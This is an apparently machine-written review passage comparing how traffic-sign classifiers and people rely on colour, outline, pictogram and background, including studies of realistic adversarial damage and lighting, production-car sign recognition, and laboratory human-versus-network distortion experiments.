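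The team used the images to find out what information a trained network holds in its inner layers. They trained five networks, four CNNs and a vision transformer, on ordinary GTSRB photographs. They then fitted linear probes without changing the networks. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of a layer's values to predict whether the image contains, for example, an octagon. They scored the probes with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms.

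The probes identified colour and outline almost perfectly, with average scores of about 0.99 or higher for every network. They did much worse on symbols, where the averages ranged from 0.22 for the transformer to 0.65 for the best CNN. A shortage of examples probably explains the low symbol scores, since the crossed images include about 1,400 of each colour scheme but as few as 15 of some symbols. The networks can't be largely neglecting the symbol, because they scored between 0.83 and 0.985 on GTSRB itself, which includes many speed limit signs.

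A high probe score doesn't show that a network uses a cue, either. In another experiment in the same paper, the team pasted a small coloured rectangle on the left side of every GTSRB image, with a different colour for each class, and trained the networks on these images. The transformer then scored only 0.13 on the original data, compared with 0.92 after normal training, so it had evidently learned to rely on the rectangle. The probes could still read the sign's colour and outline from its inner layers almost perfectly, even though the network made very little use of this information.

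Dankworth and colleagues give a similar warning about their own measure, which checks whether a network's answers agree with rules such as "a red octagon with the word STOP is a stop sign". A network can satisfy such rules while basing its answers on something else. A more direct test would have classifiers name the blue diamond stop signs to see which cue determines their answers, although the strangeness of the images would complicate this too.

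### The influence of a sign's surroundings

The scene behind a sign can also be a cue. Warnings about wildlife usually stand beside country roads and warnings about children in towns, so trees or houses in the picture could help a network choose between them. Heat maps often show that a classifier gives some weight to the background, and engineers tend to treat this as a symptom of poor training.

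To test that idea, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) rendered six sets of artificial photographs for *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*. The sets contain 541,200 images and cover 82 German signs. Three sets show each sign in its usual urban or rural surroundings, and the other three use surroundings the software chose at random. The sets also differ in how much the camera angle varies. The rendering software adds simulated dirt and wear, as described in *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025), which compares the software's output with GTSRB.

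The team trained three CNNs on each set and measured how much of the positive weight in their heat maps fell on the sign. They used Kernel SHAP, which covers parts of the image in many combinations. For signs seen straight on, ConvNeXt-Small's share was 65.9% after training with random backgrounds and 63.3% after training with the usual ones. The network had therefore learned to use the background slightly more when it was informative. The difference was smaller for ResNet50, at 74.2% against 73.1%.

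Mixing up the surroundings barely changed accuracy. After training with the usual backgrounds, ConvNeXt-Small classified 99.88% of test images correctly when signs stood in their usual places and 99.80% when they didn't, a difference of about 40 images in 49,200. Yet more than a third of the heat map's weight lay outside the sign, so the share of weight on a cue is a poor guide to how many answers would change without it. These signs were mostly easy to read, though, and the background might matter more if the sign were badly bleached. Sielemann and colleagues suggest adding heavier overexposure and occlusion in later work.

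The results also depend on the heat-map method. When the team repeated the measurement with Grad-CAM, which works backwards from the answer to one of the network's later layers, the share of weight on the sign rose to about 92% for ResNet50. For ConvNeXt-Small on signs seen straight on, the result reversed, and the network trained with random backgrounds had less weight on the sign (54.7%) than the one trained with the usual backgrounds (58.7%).

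In another experiment, they trained new networks on signs of a single shape, with 25 round, 25 triangular or 25 rectangular types, so that the outline could not help to tell the classes apart. The table shows the share of Kernel SHAP weight that falls on the sign for ConvNeXt-Small.

| Test signs | Trained on all 82 types | Trained on that shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Round | 64.7% | 68.9% |
| Triangular | 58.3% | 65.7% |
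| Rectangular | 72.2% | 75.3% |

The weight moved inwards in every case, and also for the other two CNNs. Sielemann and colleagues think this is because recognising an outline requires comparing the sign with what lies just outside it. If so, some of the weight that seems to fall on the background reflects the network's use of the sign's shape. But the single-shape networks also had fewer classes to separate and fewer training images, and either difference could have contributed to the shift. A network trained on 25 signs of mixed shapes would make a better comparison.

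The differences between the rows are harder to interpret. A triangle fills half of the smallest rectangle around it and a circle 79%, so even a heat map that spread its weight evenly would give triangles the lowest share. This difference in shape doesn't affect the comparison within each row, which uses the same test images.

### Stop signs with a feature removed

Researchers have also removed single features from images of road signs and from everyday photographs, then tested people and machines on the results. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* includes such a test on computer-generated images that resemble stop signs. For each condition, the team made three images that lacked a feature and checked by eye that the other features remained. A hundred people took part. The table gives the percentage of "stop sign" answers.

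| Feature removed | People | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35 | 62 |
| Colour | 28 | 69 |
| Text | 19 | 82 |
| Pattern | 37 | 71 |
| All of these | 16 | 54 |

People gave fewer "stop sign" answers to images without text than to any others except those with every feature removed. Detectors gave the most "stop sign" answers to images without text, and removing shape lowered their score more than removing any other single feature. The paper again concludes that people depend mainly on text, and adds that detectors rely more on shape and colour.

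The direction of this difference is plausible, but the sizes mean little because the team used images it had optimised to trigger detectors, not ordinary stop signs with a part missing. With every listed feature removed, 54% of the images still triggered detectors, so something else in them must have produced many of the detections. The table also has no row for images with nothing removed. In a separate survey in the same paper, 90% of people said that an ordinary stop sign was real, but that survey used different images, so the figure can't serve as a baseline.

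Each condition had only three images, so one odd picture could shift a score by many points, however many people looked at it. The difference between 28% and 37% may therefore come only from the choice of images. People's scores were low in every condition, even when the word was present, which suggests that the images didn't look much like stop signs.

The human answers are also somewhat ambiguous. A person who sees a red octagon with no word on it may recognise the outline and still say that it isn't a stop sign, because the word is missing. The same person, driving up to a bleached octagon at a junction, would have good reason to stop. The test shows that people seldom accepted these images as stop signs without the text, but it doesn't show that they can't use the outline.

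### Why detectors and classifiers seem to disagree

The Austrian and German classifiers relied mainly on pictograms, whereas removing the text affected the stop sign detectors least and removing the shape affected them most. The results probably differ mainly because detectors and classifiers have different tasks.

A detector has to separate signs from everything else in a street scene, including brake lights, shopfronts and leaves. Few of these are red octagons or discs with a red ring, so outline and colour help, and both remain visible at distances where letters are blurred. A classifier usually starts from a crop of a sign, and if that sign is round with a red ring, only the pictogram can identify its type.

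Maletzky and colleagues left detectors out of their study because of this difference. They reasoned that a new pictogram doesn't change a sign's shape or overall appearance, which is probably what a detector mainly uses. They did not test this, and the feature-removal figures support it only weakly. The single-shape experiment by Sielemann and colleagues gives some indirect support, although it tested classifiers. When the outline no longer distinguished between classes, the networks gave more weight to the sign's interior, as expected if the cues a network uses depend on what it has to distinguish.

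The choice of signs probably explains part of the disagreement too. The feature-removal test used only stop signs, which are the only octagonal signs, so their outline shows both that a sign is present and which sign it is. The 24 types in the pictogram study included no octagon or other unique outline. A classifier might well use shape if stop signs were among its classes, and a detector that reports speed limits still has to distinguish the digits. Since many detectors also name the signs they find, the balance between outline and pictogram should vary by class within one program. Researchers would have to test a detector and a classifier on the same stop signs and speed limits, each with one cue removed, to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the sign.

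If the explanation is right, damage to a sign can disrupt detection but not classification, or the reverse. Suppose the red ring of an 80 sign has bleached away but its black digits are intact. A detector might miss the sign, while a classifier given a good crop could still identify the number. If mud covered the left side of the 8 instead, the detector would probably still find the sign, but the classifier might label it a 30.

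## Realistic damage and lighting that mislead sign classifiers

Signs can be damaged in countless ways, and a test that tries a few at random could easily miss the worst. Some researchers therefore use a program to search for the damage or lighting that a particular classifier handles worst. An adversarial example is an image that such a search has chosen or altered so that the classifier gets it wrong. The studies closest to ordinary wear limit the search to changes that might occur on a real road, such as cracks, shadows, patches of sunlight and stray leaves.

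### What a worst-case search measures

These studies usually report a success rate, the percentage of sign images for which the search found at least one misleading version. This rate can be much higher than the classifier's error rate on randomly damaged signs, because the search tries many patterns of damage on each image and needs only one to work. Suppose that one pattern in a hundred misleads the classifier. Its error rate on randomly damaged signs would be 1%, but a search that tries 450 random patterns on an image would find a misleading one with a probability of 1 − 0.99^450, or about 99%. A guided search needs fewer attempts, because it builds on the patterns that came closest to working.

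A high attack success rate shows that some plausible damage defeats the classifier. Engineers need to know this because years of weather on many signs will produce some unlikely patterns. To find out how often ordinary wear causes errors, they need photographs of worn signs chosen without regard to their effect on the classifier. To compare the classifier with people, they must also have people name the signs in the same images.

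### A search through wear and tear

In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 2,272 photographs of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. The generator learned to add cracks, fading, rust, peeling paint and dirt to a picture of a clean sign, and a set of numbers controls how the damage looks. A search varies these numbers, keeps the version that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer, and makes the damage more severe until the classifier's answer changes or the severity reaches a limit. It tries at most 450 versions of each sign.

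The team tested eight classifiers, five CNNs and three transformers, on two small sets of images. One has 604 test images of 14 sign types from mixed sources, and the other has 309 high-quality GTSRB images of ten types. The table gives the average success rates, along with those of three earlier methods that the team ran on the same classifiers. The last two columns give the share of pixels that changed noticeably and how much of that changed area lay in a single connected patch.

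| Search over | Success, mixed set (%) | Success, GTSRB set (%) | Pixels changed (%) | In the largest patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser beams | 70.1 | 59.7 | 26.6 | 68 |
| Shadows | 81.4 | 73.5 | 27.0 | 52 |
| Reflected light | 86.5 | 85.4 | 49.3 | 46 |
| Wear and tear | 91.4 | 93.3 | 35.1 | 28 |

The success rates for wear depend partly on the severity limit, which Irshad and colleagues set so that the search would succeed about 98% of the time. A lower limit would have given lower success rates. They used similarity to the clean image as a stand-in for realism.

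The team also tested each classifier on the images made against the other seven. This is closer to ordinary damage, because the search had no access to the tested classifier's outputs. Average error rates were 45% to 64% on the mixed set and 28% to 41% on the GTSRB set. On the mixed set, ResNet-18 misread 25% to 28% of the images made against each of six other classifiers, and 38% of those made against the seventh. DenseNet-121 misread 56% to 61% and 69%, respectively. The error rate therefore depended mostly on the classifier being tested and rather little on the one the search had targeted. Much of the generated damage was probably hard for classifiers in general, and tuning it to one of them made it harder still. Measuring error rates on damage generated without any search would test this directly.

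A classifier with no special training correctly identified 90.1% of photographs of real damaged signs. Its error rate of about 10% is a much better guide to the effect of ordinary damage than the search's success rate of over 90%. It may still overstate errors on a typical road, because a collection of damaged signs leaves out the many signs that have only faded a little, and the classifiers were trained on about 2,000 images at most.

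Adding generated damage to half of the training images raised accuracy on real damaged signs to 95.4%, cutting errors by more than half. Training with common distortions such as blur and noise raised accuracy to 93.4%. The same kind of retraining gave only partial protection against the search for misleading damage, which still succeeded on about half of the mixed set and 64% of the GTSRB set.

None of these figures measures the gap between classifiers and people. The study's 32 participants rated how realistic the images looked on a scale from 1 to 5, but did not have to identify the signs. Real signs averaged 4.17, generated wear 3.66, laser beams 2.17 and shadows 1.66. A speed limit sign whose digits have peeled away can look realistic but be unreadable, and destroying the digits is one way to lower a classifier's confidence. The team trained the generator to preserve a sign's content,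 which should limit this problem, but the realism ratings don't show how many of the signs people could still read.

At least some of the damaged images kept enough information to identify the sign. Cleaning them up with two programs before classification raised accuracy from under 4% to between 39% and 52%, whereas guessing among 10 or 14 sign types would give 10% or less.

### What the damage patterns suggest about cues

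The table shows that generated wear is scattered. It changed about a third of the pixels, but the largest connected patch made up only 28% of the changed area. For a laser beam or a shadow, the largest patch made up at least half. Many small patches would interrupt the strokes of a digit and add texture, but leave most of the sign's outline intact. This fits a classifier that relies on local shape. But the measurements cover only where and how much the pixels changed, so they don't separate faded colour from cracks.

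The heat maps are similarly ambiguous. In one example, the classifier misidentified a damaged speed limit sign even though the influential region stayed on the 8. A broken stroke or a loss of contrast in the digit could explain the error, which doesn't seem to come from a shift of influence to the background. The maps also highlighted the edges of shadows and reflections, which suggests that false contours contributed to the errors on those signs.

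Irshad and colleagues also compared their generated wear with images from a method that changes only colour. By a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, the colour-only images were further from real damaged signs (37.0) than the generated wear was (25.5). Real damage evidently involves more than colour, so a classifier that ignored colour would still have trouble with it. Researchers could apply the colour and brightness changes in the generated damage separately to find out how much each matters.

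The effect also occurred in photographs of physical signs. The team printed a clean and a damaged 50 sign and photographed both indoors and outdoors. The classifier misread the damaged print from various distances and angles.

### Sunlight, shadows and leaves

Light can mislead a classifier even when the sign is undamaged. Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, trained a program to simulate a patch of sunlight or torchlight on a sign, then searched for patches that caused errors. They tested two classifiers of German signs and two of American signs from a collection called LISA. The table gives the search's success rates when it could try 120 patches.

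| Classifier | Bright images (%) | Dark images (%) | Bright images after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, first | 65 | 94 | 18 |
| German signs, second | 61 | 93 | 17 |
| American signs, first | 82 | 87 | 21 |
| American signs, second | 73 | 99 | 12 |

Hsiao and colleagues call the dark images night-time images, although they sorted them only by average lightness. They think the German classifiers did worse on these images because GTSRB has little night-time footage, whereas LISA has a lot. That explanation is plausible for GTSRB, whose organisers filmed by day. But the second American classifier also did much worse on dark images, so training on night-time pictures didn't reliably protect against a patch of light.

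The light changes the saturation of red areas and puts reflections on black ones, which weakens the colour of the border and the contrast of the pictogram. It also adds a bright shape with its own edge. In a comparison of patch shapes, circles misled classifiers on 81% of German signs and triangles on 69%. The difference was larger on American signs, at 63% against 30%. Hsiao and colleagues suggest that circles worked better because perfect circles of light were rare in the training images. However, a triangle takes more numbers to describe than a circle, so a search with the same number of attempts may have been worse at finding effective triangles.

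The team also tested four real signs on their campus, lighting them with sunlight reflected from a mirror by day and with a torch at night. The classifier misread all four both times. It classified the general danger sign as a warning about right of way at the next junction, with 62% confidence by day and 99% at night. Both signs are triangles with a red border, so the classifier may have recognised the outline and colour but misread the pictogram because of the light. The team used the search to choose where to aim the light, so the result doesn't show how often low sun or passing headlights would cause the same errors.

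Retraining on the simulated patches helped much more here than it did against generated wear, perhaps because one round patch is much simpler than a combination of rust, cracks and fading.

A shadow mostly lowers brightness. It doesn't move the sign's outline or pictogram, but it adds a false edge across them. Shadows misled the classifiers in the wear-and-tear study on 81% and 73% of the images, but people rated them the least realistic, so the search may have found shadows that trees and poles rarely cast.

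In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared shadows, patches of light and simulated obstructions on GTSRB and another sign collection. CNNs with spatial transformers, like the one at the top of the GTSRB leaderboard, were the most robust, especially to changes in lighting. The lighting result is a little surprising because spatial transformers correct a sign's position and size, not its brightness. One guess is that they help by enlarging the pictogram and cropping out some of the disturbance.

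*Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* takes the idea of a natural obstruction literally.

The 2024 paper uses a leaf lying on the sign to mislead the classifier. The leaf completely hides the part of the sign behind it, usually some of the pictogram or outline, and adds its own colour and contour. An error could come from the hidden part or from the added leaf. Painting over the same area in the sign's background colour would help to separate these causes, because it would hide the same part without adding a leaf.

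### Requiring machines to cope where people can

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured how much an image can change before people's answers get worse, then required classifiers to handle the same range of change. The task was to recognise cars, but the method could also apply to signs.

Δ measures the amount of change on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if people can't see the change or if the change improves the picture. Otherwise it is one minus a standard score for how much visual information survives, so a value near 1 means very little of that information is left.

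About 2,000 people saw images for 200 milliseconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". The team tested eight kinds of change, including blur, frost, brightness and colour, with 1,000 altered images per kind and five answers per image. The tolerated range ends where people's performance drops by a statistically significant amount. For accuracy, that limit was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.87 for brightness and 0.84 for frost, but only 0.48 for random shifts of colour.

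Hu and colleagues then stated two requirements for a classifier f:

- **Correctness:** A(f, Δ ≤ t) ≥ A(f), where A(f) is the classifier's accuracy on the original images, and A(f, Δ ≤ t) is its accuracy on altered images within the range t that people tolerate.
- **Consistency:** S(f, Δ ≤ u) ≥ S(f, Δ ≤ ε), where S is the share of altered images that get the same answer as their originals, u is the range over which people's own answers stay consistent, and ε is a very small change.

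The consistency requirement needs no correct labels, because it compares the classifier only with itself.

One of their examples uses three photographs and six copies with altered brightness. ResNet50 correctly classifies one of the three originals and two of the six copies. Its accuracy is 33% in both cases, so it meets the correctness requirement. It gives five of the six copies (83%) the same answer as their originals, but it fails the consistency requirement because this is lower than the 100% for the three copies with the smallest changes. The example also shows a weakness in the correctness requirement. A classifier that is wrong two times out of three can pass because the requirement compares it with its own accuracy on clean images, not with people's accuracy.

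None of the 13 image classifiers the team tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Accuracy fell short by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points on ordinary photographs and by 0.8 to 8 points on a set of tiny, low-resolution images. Some classifiers scored slightly above the consistency requirement, but not by enough to be sure they met it.

A classifier meets the 95% condition only if the data show, with 95% confidence, that it does at least as well as people. With added noise, ResNet50 fell short on correctness by 0.45 points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. It would have passed if the shortfall plus 1.645 standard deviations had been zero or less, but the sum was about 1.45. A shortfall this small could easily be due to chance, so the failure is weaker evidence of a human advantage than "none of 13" suggests.

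The limits apply only to the task, the kind of image and the kind of change that people were tested on. Someone who can still spot a car through heavy blur might be unable to tell a 30 from an 80, so a version for road signs would need new experiments with people. The measure of change suits blur, noise and loss of contrast, so it is reasonable for bleaching, but not for a leaf that completely hides one digit, because the importance of the hidden area depends on what was there.

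The requirement also concerns average accuracy, so a classifier could meet it and still fail on rare patterns of damage. A search like the one by Irshad and colleagues could look for those patterns. If it were limited to images in which people can still name the sign, it would find only failures that people don't share.

### Production cars and altered signs

The best field evidence comes from new signs altered with paper or paint, not from naturally worn ones. For *Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars* (2021), Darko Babić, Dario Babić and colleagues drove 17 cars from 14 brands past four speed limit signs and three no-overtaking signs on a university campus in Zagreb. They repeated the drive with eight kinds of alteration and noted what each car displayed.

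| Alteration | Correct (%) | Nothing shown (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 22 | 5 |
| Red rim covered in black | 59 | 36 | 5 |
| Small change to the symbol, first version | 20 | 53 | 27 |
| Small change to the symbol, second version | 4 | 82 | 14 |
| Last digit hidden, or car symbols hidden or mirrored | 34 | 63 | 3 |
| Half the face covered (three versions), or graffiti | 0–1 | 98–100 | 0–2 |

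Covering the red rim removed a colour cue but kept the round outline, and the cars still recognised most of the signs they had recognised before. Small changes to the symbol reduced recognition much more. This agrees with the Austrian and German pictogram study, in which classifiers relied mainly on the pictogram, although the technical details of these cars' systems are secret.

The small changes included a piece of black paper that made a 60 look like an 80. A driver might well have made the same mistake, and no drivers took part, so the 27% error rate doesn't measure a gap between people and machines. The cars also made some errors that a driver in good light would probably have avoided, such as when a car sometimes displayed 30 for a clean, unaltered 90.

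When black paper covered half of a sign, nearly every car displayed nothing. The detector may have missed the sign, or the system may have found it and withheld an uncertain answer. An ordinary laboratory classifier can't withhold an answer, so a car may display nothing for a half-covered sign that the classifier would get wrong. Some of the displays were blank because not every car shows overtaking bans.

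Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page in its owner's manual, warns that the system may not work properly if a sign is dirty, hard to see in bad weather, or partly hidden by objects or shadows. The page gives no failure rates.

### Video, memory and maps

A car films a sign many times as it approaches, and a single good frame may be enough. If each frame of a damaged sign independently has a 90% chance of being unreadable, the chance of missing the sign in all of 30 frames is 0.9^30, or about 4%. In practice, failures cluster by sign, so the chance is higher. The winning program in the GTSRB contest recognised the overexposed right-of-way sign in about half of its frames, so a car that kept the best reading might have displayed it correctly.

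A car's memory of signs has a large effect in practice. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that published methods for misleading sign recognition failed in 28 of 30 tests on four production car models. Three of the four models still had a sign in memory 60 seconds after the testers hid it. Once such a car has read a sign from one angle, a reflection that hides the sign a moment later does not change the display. Success rates for single images therefore overstate the risk that a car will miss a sign. Memory could also keep a wrong reading on display after the sign has become clear.

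Seeing a sign in several frames helps a classifier less if the disturbance lasts for the whole approach. *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences* describes a search for a single shadow that misleads a classifier across a sequence of GTSRB images. The search succeeded on between 52.3% and 87.5% of the sequences, depending on how many frames the classifier had to misread. Bleaching and rust also last for the whole approach, so they may mislead a classifier in a moving car more than a brief patch of sunlight does. But the shadow tests involved only a classifier, with no memory or map to correct it.

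Maps can supply a speed limit when the sign is illegible. European rules require new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which displays the limit and warns drivers who exceed it. A Council of the EU document allows the system to get the limit from signs, roadside signals, map data or a combination of them. A map can be out of date, particularly at roadworks, where the sign may be the only correct source.

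The rules also refer to human ability. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), the tests should ensure that a system "does not exceed the capability of an average human driver" in interpreting speed limit information. Here, human performance is an upper limit on what the rules should demand, whereas Hu and colleagues treat it as a minimum.

In road tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, cars' scores depended on whether they were measured by distance driven or at changes of speed limit. IOTA's *Regulatory gap affecting intelligent speed assist performance* reports that the worst of three cars displayed the right limit over 91.3% of the distance, but at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* identifies the car with one error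 in four as the MG ZS. Scoring by distance hides such errors, because a car that displays the wrong limit for 500 metres after a change and the right one for the next five kilometres still scores 91%.

Thatcham's figures don't separate errors caused by worn signs from other errors. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports Thatcham's view that better cameras, map data and ways of combining them would all help. A wrong limit on the display could come from an old map, a missed sign or a misread digit, and a correct one may not have come from the camera at all. To learn which cues a production system uses on a bleached sign, testers would have to put up real worn signs on a closed road, with limits that the map doesn't contain, and clear the car's memory before each run.

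## Noise, blur, occlusion and broken outlines in laboratory tests

Laboratory experiments are less realistic but more controlled, which avoids the complications of maps and memory. Experimenters show people and networks the same pictures, weaken one visual property in measured steps and count the correct answers at each step. Most use pictures of animals and everyday objects, so they bear on road signs only by analogy. The tests of outlines are the most relevant, since the outline is the cue that most often survives on a bleached stop sign.

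### Setting up a fair comparison

Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, choose among 1,000 classes, over a hundred of which are breeds of dog. Few people could do the same, so *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) gave people and networks the same 16 familiar categories, such as dog, car, clock and bottle. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the method from four kinds of distortion to twelve. A network's answer was the category whose classes had the highest total probability. Random guessing would be correct 1 time in 16, or 6.25%.

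Each human trial lasted 2.2 seconds. People looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, the picture for 200, and a patch of random noise for 200. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and had to guess if they were unsure. The picture spanned three degrees of the visual field, about as much as a 75-centimetre road sign seen from 14 metres.

The noise patch acts as a mask. In the brain, early visual areas send signals forward to later ones, which send signals back. The networks in these studies only pass signals forward, so the experimenters used the mask to block as much of the brain's feedback as they could.

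People who see a picture only briefly therefore get no second look and less of this feedback. Every picture appeared for the same 200 milliseconds, so the experiments don't measure how much this lowered accuracy, but the scores on undamaged pictures give some idea. People recognised a little over 90% of full-contrast pictures and 80.5% of the noise-free pictures in the noise experiment, which were grey and low in contrast. Given a few seconds, they could probably tell a dog from a clock in nearly all of both sets, so the time limits may have lowered their scores by anything from a few percentage points to almost twenty.

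A driver approaching a sign has much longer to look at it than people do in these time-limited tests. The time limits may therefore be the reason when a network outperforms people, and when people outperform the network, their lead would presumably be larger if they had more time.

The mask probably doesn't block all useful feedback in the brain, so a person tested with one is still not equivalent to a feedforward network. Van Dyck and Gruber (2020), in *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, cite recordings from monkeys in which brain activity took about 30 milliseconds longer to settle for difficult images than for easy ones, which is short compared with 200 milliseconds.

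### Low contrast, noise and blur

The 2017 experiments compared three well-known networks of the time, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, with three to five people per experiment. Reducing contrast is the laboratory change most like fading. At full contrast, people, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 all scored between about 91% and 94%, and AlexNet scored 84%. As contrast fell, AlexNet and GoogLeNet got worse faster than people did, but VGG-16 did not. At 1% contrast, VGG-16 still got 17.5% right, while people and the other two networks did no better than chance. People therefore had no consistent advantage when only contrast was reduced, even over networks of that period. However, the experiments faded the whole picture, whereas bleaching fades only the sign.

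Noise had a much larger effect. In the lightest noise condition that Geirhos and colleagues describe in detail, each pixel's brightness shifted by a random amount of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Viewer | No noise | Light noise | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5 | 75.1 | 5.4 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9 | 44.0 | 45.9 |
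| GoogLeNet | 81.7 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| AlexNet | 70.0 | 19.3 | 50.7 |

Two of the networks were more accurate than people on the clean pictures, but got only about half as many right, or fewer, when the pictures had a light grain. Accuracy on clean images was therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on damaged ones.

The 2018 experiments repeated this pattern with VGG-19, GoogLeNet and the deeper ResNet-152. People and networks did about equally well on pictures with colour removed or altered. People had a small advantage at low contrast and a larger one with noise, blur and rotation. They were also well ahead on pictures filtered to remove broad areas of light and dark and keep mainly the edges. Blur does roughly the reverse, removing fine edges and leaving the broad areas. People did better in both cases, so relying on coarse form alone or fine contours alone can't explain their advantage.

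The networks' wrong answers were also concentrated in a few categories. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers that go to each category. Entropy is 4 bits when answers are spread evenly over all 16 categories and 0 when every answer is the same. The entropy of people's answers stayed fairly close to 4 bits as the pictures got worse. ResNet-152 labelled almost every very noisy picture "bottle", while another distortion produced mostly "dog" or "bird".

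Sign classifiers may also have default answers of this kind. If a classifier labels most illegible signs as a 50 speed limit, it will get illegible 50 signs right without recognising them. A test of damaged signs can expose this only if it includes many classes and counts how often the classifier gives each answer.

### Networks trained on a single distortion

People have seen rain, fog and dirty windows all their lives, but these networks had learned from mostly clean photographs. To find out how much this mattered, the 2018 team trained copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, from scratch, each on pictures with one kind of distortion. Each copy beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on.

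The advantage didn't carry over to other kinds of noise. The team trained one copy on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels fully black or white. Its accuracy fell to about chance on uniform noise, the kind in the table above. The reverse was also true. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, although the team didn't formally test people on the salt-and-pepper kind. Training on eight conditions at once gave good results on all eight, but accuracy on whichever kind of noise the team had left out was only 11% to 14%, compared with above 70% for a copy trained specifically on that noise.

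The noisy pictures evidently contained enough information for an ordinary CNN to identify the objects, so the earlier networks failed because of distribution shift. The distortion experiments therefore measure how well recognition survives unfamiliar damage, and are weak evidence of which cue a network uses in undamaged pictures.

### Swirled shapes and false colours

Van Dyck and Gruber tested the role of cues more directly by distorting shape and colour separately. They chose seven kinds of primate, including gorillas, baboons and ring-tailed lemurs, so that people, like the networks, would have to learn the categories. The 65 participants studied 15 photographs of each kind, practised on three more, and then classified altered pictures at their own pace, with no mask. Three networks already trained on ImageNet were trained further on the same photographs.

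Some test pictures had a whirl effect, which twists the image around its centre and bends every contour. Others had a red, green or blue overlay. The table gives the percentage correct, with the median shown for people. Random guessing would score 14.3%.

| Picture | People | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 85.7 | 76.2 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Mild whirl | 81.0 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
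| Medium whirl | 76.2 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 61.9 |
| Strong whirl | 61.9 | 33.3 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| Colour overlay | 81.0 | 38.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 |

The strongest whirl lowered accuracy for both people and networks, but the colour overlay affected almost only the networks. Their accuracy fell by about 40 points on average, while the median person's fell by five. In the 2017 experiments, turning pictures grey lowered networks' accuracy by about five points. This suggests that false colour impairs networks far more than missing colour does, which agrees with the patch experiments on German signs. However, the two studies used different tasks, and a strong overlay may also hide some detail.

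The networks' mistakes before their extra training support this. They labelled some green-tinted primates "cucumber" and some whirled ones "snail" or "coil", so the distortion itself had become a cue for another class. A stop sign that has faded to orange or stands under yellow street lighting may therefore be harder for a classifier to recognise than one bleached to white.

Each percentage is based on only 21 pictures, so one picture changes a score by nearly five points, and ResNet-50's 23.8% means five correct answers. The conditions also used different photographs. These limitations can't fully explain the large gaps under the overlay, but GoogLeNet's deficit on the mild whirl is only one picture.

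### Silhouettes, glass figurines and scrambled parts

A bleached stop sign against dark trees is close to a silhouette. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on several kinds of picture that keep an object's shape but lose most of its surface. The networks recognised some silhouettes but showed no ability to recognise line outlines or glass figurines, which have an animal's shape without its fur or colour. A later paper by the group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, adds that the networks did especially poorly on silhouettes of animals, and cites an earlier study in which networks classified about 40% of silhouettes correctly.

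Distribution shift could account for much of this, because training sets of photographs contain few line drawings or glass elephants. The difference between the results for silhouettes and outlines is still informative, because both have the same global shape and a network that had extracted that shape should have done about equally well on them. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks treat an object's outer boundary like any other edge.

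Their last experiment compared the roles of global and local shape. They took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall form but kept many of the local contours. People's accuracy dropped to 28%, while the networks gave the same answers as before. The team then altered the contours locally and preserved the overall form. People had no difficulty recognising these silhouettes, but the networks stopped classifying them correctly.

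The first half of this experiment is the stronger evidence. Rearranged silhouettes are very unfamiliar pictures, so distribution shift should have caused errors, but none appeared. The networks evidently didn't rely on the parts being in the right places. The second half is open to the usual objection that the altered contours were new to the networks.

If a sign classifier relies on local shape as AlexNet and VGG-19 do, rust or snow that roughens a sign's rim might impair recognition more than a person would expect. But those two networks were trained to separate a thousand kinds of object, few of which have a fixed outline. The octagon is more useful for telling signs apart, so a network trained on signs may be more likely to learn it, and the probes on German sign classifiers found outline information in their inner layers.

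### Missing corners and missing edges

Some parts of an outline may matter more than others for recognition. In 1987 the psychologist Irving Biederman proposed that people recognise objects by breaking them into simple solid parts, which he called geons, and noting how the parts fit together. A mug, for instance, is a cylinder with a curved handle on its side. According to the theory, viewers find the boundaries between parts at sharp inward corners, where several contours meet. They can continue a straight edge across a gap in its middle, but a missing corner removes the evidence of where one part stops and the next begins.

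Biederman tested how well people recognise objects with broken outlines, using line drawings of 18 objects with 25%, 45% or 65% of the contour deleted, either at the corners or between them. People saw the drawings for 100, 200 or 750 milliseconds, and they made more errors when the corners were missing.

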